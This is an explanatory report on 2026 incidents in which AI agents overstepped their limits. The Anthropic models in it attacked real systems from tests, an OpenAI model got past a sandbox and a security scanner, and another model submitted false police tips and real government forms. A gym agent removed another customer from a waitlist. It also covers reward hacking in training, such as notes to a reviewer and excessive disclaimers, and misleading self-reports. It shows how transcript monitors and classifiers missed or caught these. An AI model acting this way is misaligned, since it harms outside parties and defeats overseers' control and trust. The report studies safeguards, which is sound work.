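This is reassuring about large intrusions but less so about smaller ones. Finding four incidents that the company already knew about is a weak test of recall, particularly if those incidents shaped the search. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the Claude models whose work it read. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied heavily on model judges in its assessment and could not check all their verdicts by hand.

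### Relying on what the model said it believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It relied largely on the models' own reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

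Several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript support the new interpretation. In one, the researchers took each result that the model's commands had returned during the incident and showed it on its own, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of these results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

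The researchers also edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of continuations in which the model recognized that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

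If the model had acted mainly because it thought nothing was real, the added signs should have changed its behavior as well as its words, so its stated belief seems to explain little of what it did. But the edited transcripts already contained many of the model's earlier steps, and it may have continued partly to stay consistent with them. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

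Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning identified the target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of cases, but when they asked who had authorized it, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. In replays of the transcript, the model acted against the real system 69% of the time. The rate barely changed, to 67%, with more evidence that the company was real, but fell to 23% with a notice on the system forbidding access and to zero with a message from the operator.

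An explicit limit can lose its effect quickly, though. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next action which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped 40% of the time. Stating the scope once at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect, whereas blocking the network connection would not depend on the model keeping track of the scope.

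The third model in the July account, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Anthropic had taken this as tentative evidence that newer models respond better. That evidence weakened when the researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, because the model stopped again in only about 5% of continuations. A reviewer who sees only one transcript can easily mistake a lucky outcome for consistent behavior.

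### Which monitors would have raised an alarm

The models in all four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents do similar things. Anthropic applied its other safeguards to the first three transcripts to see whether they would have helped.

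| Check | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers from released products | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

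The first row makes the cybersecurity classifiers look more useful than they were. They triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Even when given only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. They detect hacking whether or not anyone authorized it, so they would have blocked the legitimate test too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

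The auto-mode classifier is instructed to allow intended security exercises, and the internal model's run looked much like one, which may explain the low figure. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route. Auto mode falls back to asking the user after repeated denials, and Anthropic expects this would have exposed the attack, but a user may not be available during an overnight test.

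The monitor in the last row made the same mistake as Anthropic's July review by accepting Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

Belenky and colleagues found the opposite, that judges caught fewer shortcuts when they couldn't see the agent's messages. Both results can be true because the agent's reasoning helps a judge when it identifies the shortcut, but misleads the judge when it justifies the shortcut as harmless. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run flagged by either version, though this would produce more false alarms.

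Anthropic says its new blocking classifier reliably catches these behaviors, but it built the classifier with these incidents in mind and gives no detection rate. The company has also added simulated versions of the incidents to its pre-release tests. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right because the incident was simulated. The auditing model also tried to provoke misbehavior, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing models.

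### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

The incidents at OpenAI came from ordinary internal work as well as tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited, monitored use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped. OpenAI suspended access because of the model's behavior.

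In one case, the model was working on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR used to test agents. Its user had told it to post results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on a public website, and got around the sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly detected and withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited the post.

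In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. After a security scanner blocked an attempt, the model found a way past the scanner and told the user in its comments that this was its aim. A check that examined each action separately would probably not have flagged any of them. The comments revealed the model's purpose, but the harness had no monitor that connected them with the sequence of actions.

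OpenAI then added a monitor that watches the run in progress and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false. OpenAI also created new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. To test the changes, it recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

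In one of the cases the monitor missed, the model tried without good reason to connect to machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop. The consequences were minor, but only because the command happened to fail on a machine already overloaded with stuck processes.

OpenAI does not give the number of monitored runs, alarms or misses, so outsiders cannot calculate the monitor's recall or precision. It reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. To judge this change, an outsider would need to know how many real problems the monitor still catches.

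### Catching shortcuts during training

Anthropic's records also describe a problem it caught within days while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff noticed the model adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks that had encouraged these behaviors.

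By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide on each one. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as exploitable scoring or no working solution. It allowed the flagged tasks back only after repairs.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept the faulty tasks in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. Automated detection moves the bottleneck to the people who must act on its warnings, and the software company that He and colleagues studied also had too few reviewers.

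To test the effect of leaving flawed tasks in training, Anthropic trained a Claude Opus model on 80 real tasks that its reviews had found exploitable. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while none of the company's released models did. Faulty tasks made up a far larger share of the training in this experiment than they normally would. The result supports but doesn't establish Anthropic's suspicion that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents.

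### Forms that reached real offices

On 9 October, after the September statement that the wider search had found nothing else as severe, Anthropic reported several milder cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the police department's public form as though it were a person who might have seen someone near the scene.

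AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports the police's timeline of the incident. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it in an internal review on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed the tip either. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic called. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. The spam mark prevented harm, but it didn't show that an AI agent had written the tip, so it gave nobody a reason to contact the company responsible.

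The instructions may have contributed to the problem. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the instructions prohibited the model from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. A check against a list of forbidden actions would have missed the form submission. A harness that blocked every submission to an outside website would have prevented it without having to judge whether the content was harmful.

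In another case, the same model repeatedly submitted a form despite explicit instructions to stop before the final confirmation, apparently because it expected another screen to appear, according to iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a State Department spokesman as saying that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all too incomplete to process.

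Anthropic groups most of these cases under "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Some may have been misunderstandings, such as the case of the expected extra screen. According to iXBT, Anthropic now cautions that a model's explanations of its actions are not enough to establish its motives. This is more careful than its position in July.

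After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip. AFP reports that it also switched off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, but NDTV Profit reports that it restricted only some types of access. According to iXBT, the new detection systems blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests. Because the company already knew about those cases, the result doesn't show how the systems would handle a new kind of mistake.

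Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The company chose the cases, rated their severity and withheld the names of the outside organizations, sometimes at their request. The Trump administration announced on the same day that AI companies must notify affected parties and correct security incidents. Companies therefore have less freedom to stay silent about incidents they find, but they can't report those they miss because they didn't search their records.

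### A customer removed from a waitlist

A user can sometimes spot a problem much sooner because they can see the result. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells a case first reported by ABC in Australia. A man named Andrew was booking a gym class using Claude through OpenClaw, the agent software in the earlier email incident. He noticed that the agent could book further ahead than the gym normally allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up the waitlist, and it did so by removing a customer ahead of him.

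The agent satisfied the wording of the request, since removing someone ahead of Andrew did improve his place. But the removal was out of scope, because Andrew had no authority over another customer's booking. A check of the final result would have confirmed that he had moved up, and a monitor for malicious instructions would have found none.

Andrew realized what had happened and asked the agent to restore the other customer, but it replied that it could not. Nothing in the report suggests that the gym or the other customer had noticed, and Andrew might not have noticed either if he had looked only at his new position. He had already seen the agent exceed the gym's limits once before making his second request, and that was a better time to stop it than any later point.

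The TechRadar writer now includes an instruction in his prompts that forbids altering other people's bookings and requires permission before anything irreversible. This instruction would have addressed this case directly, but it only guides the model. The gym's booking system could have enforced the rule about other people's bookings for every agent and customer by blocking members from cancelling each other's places.
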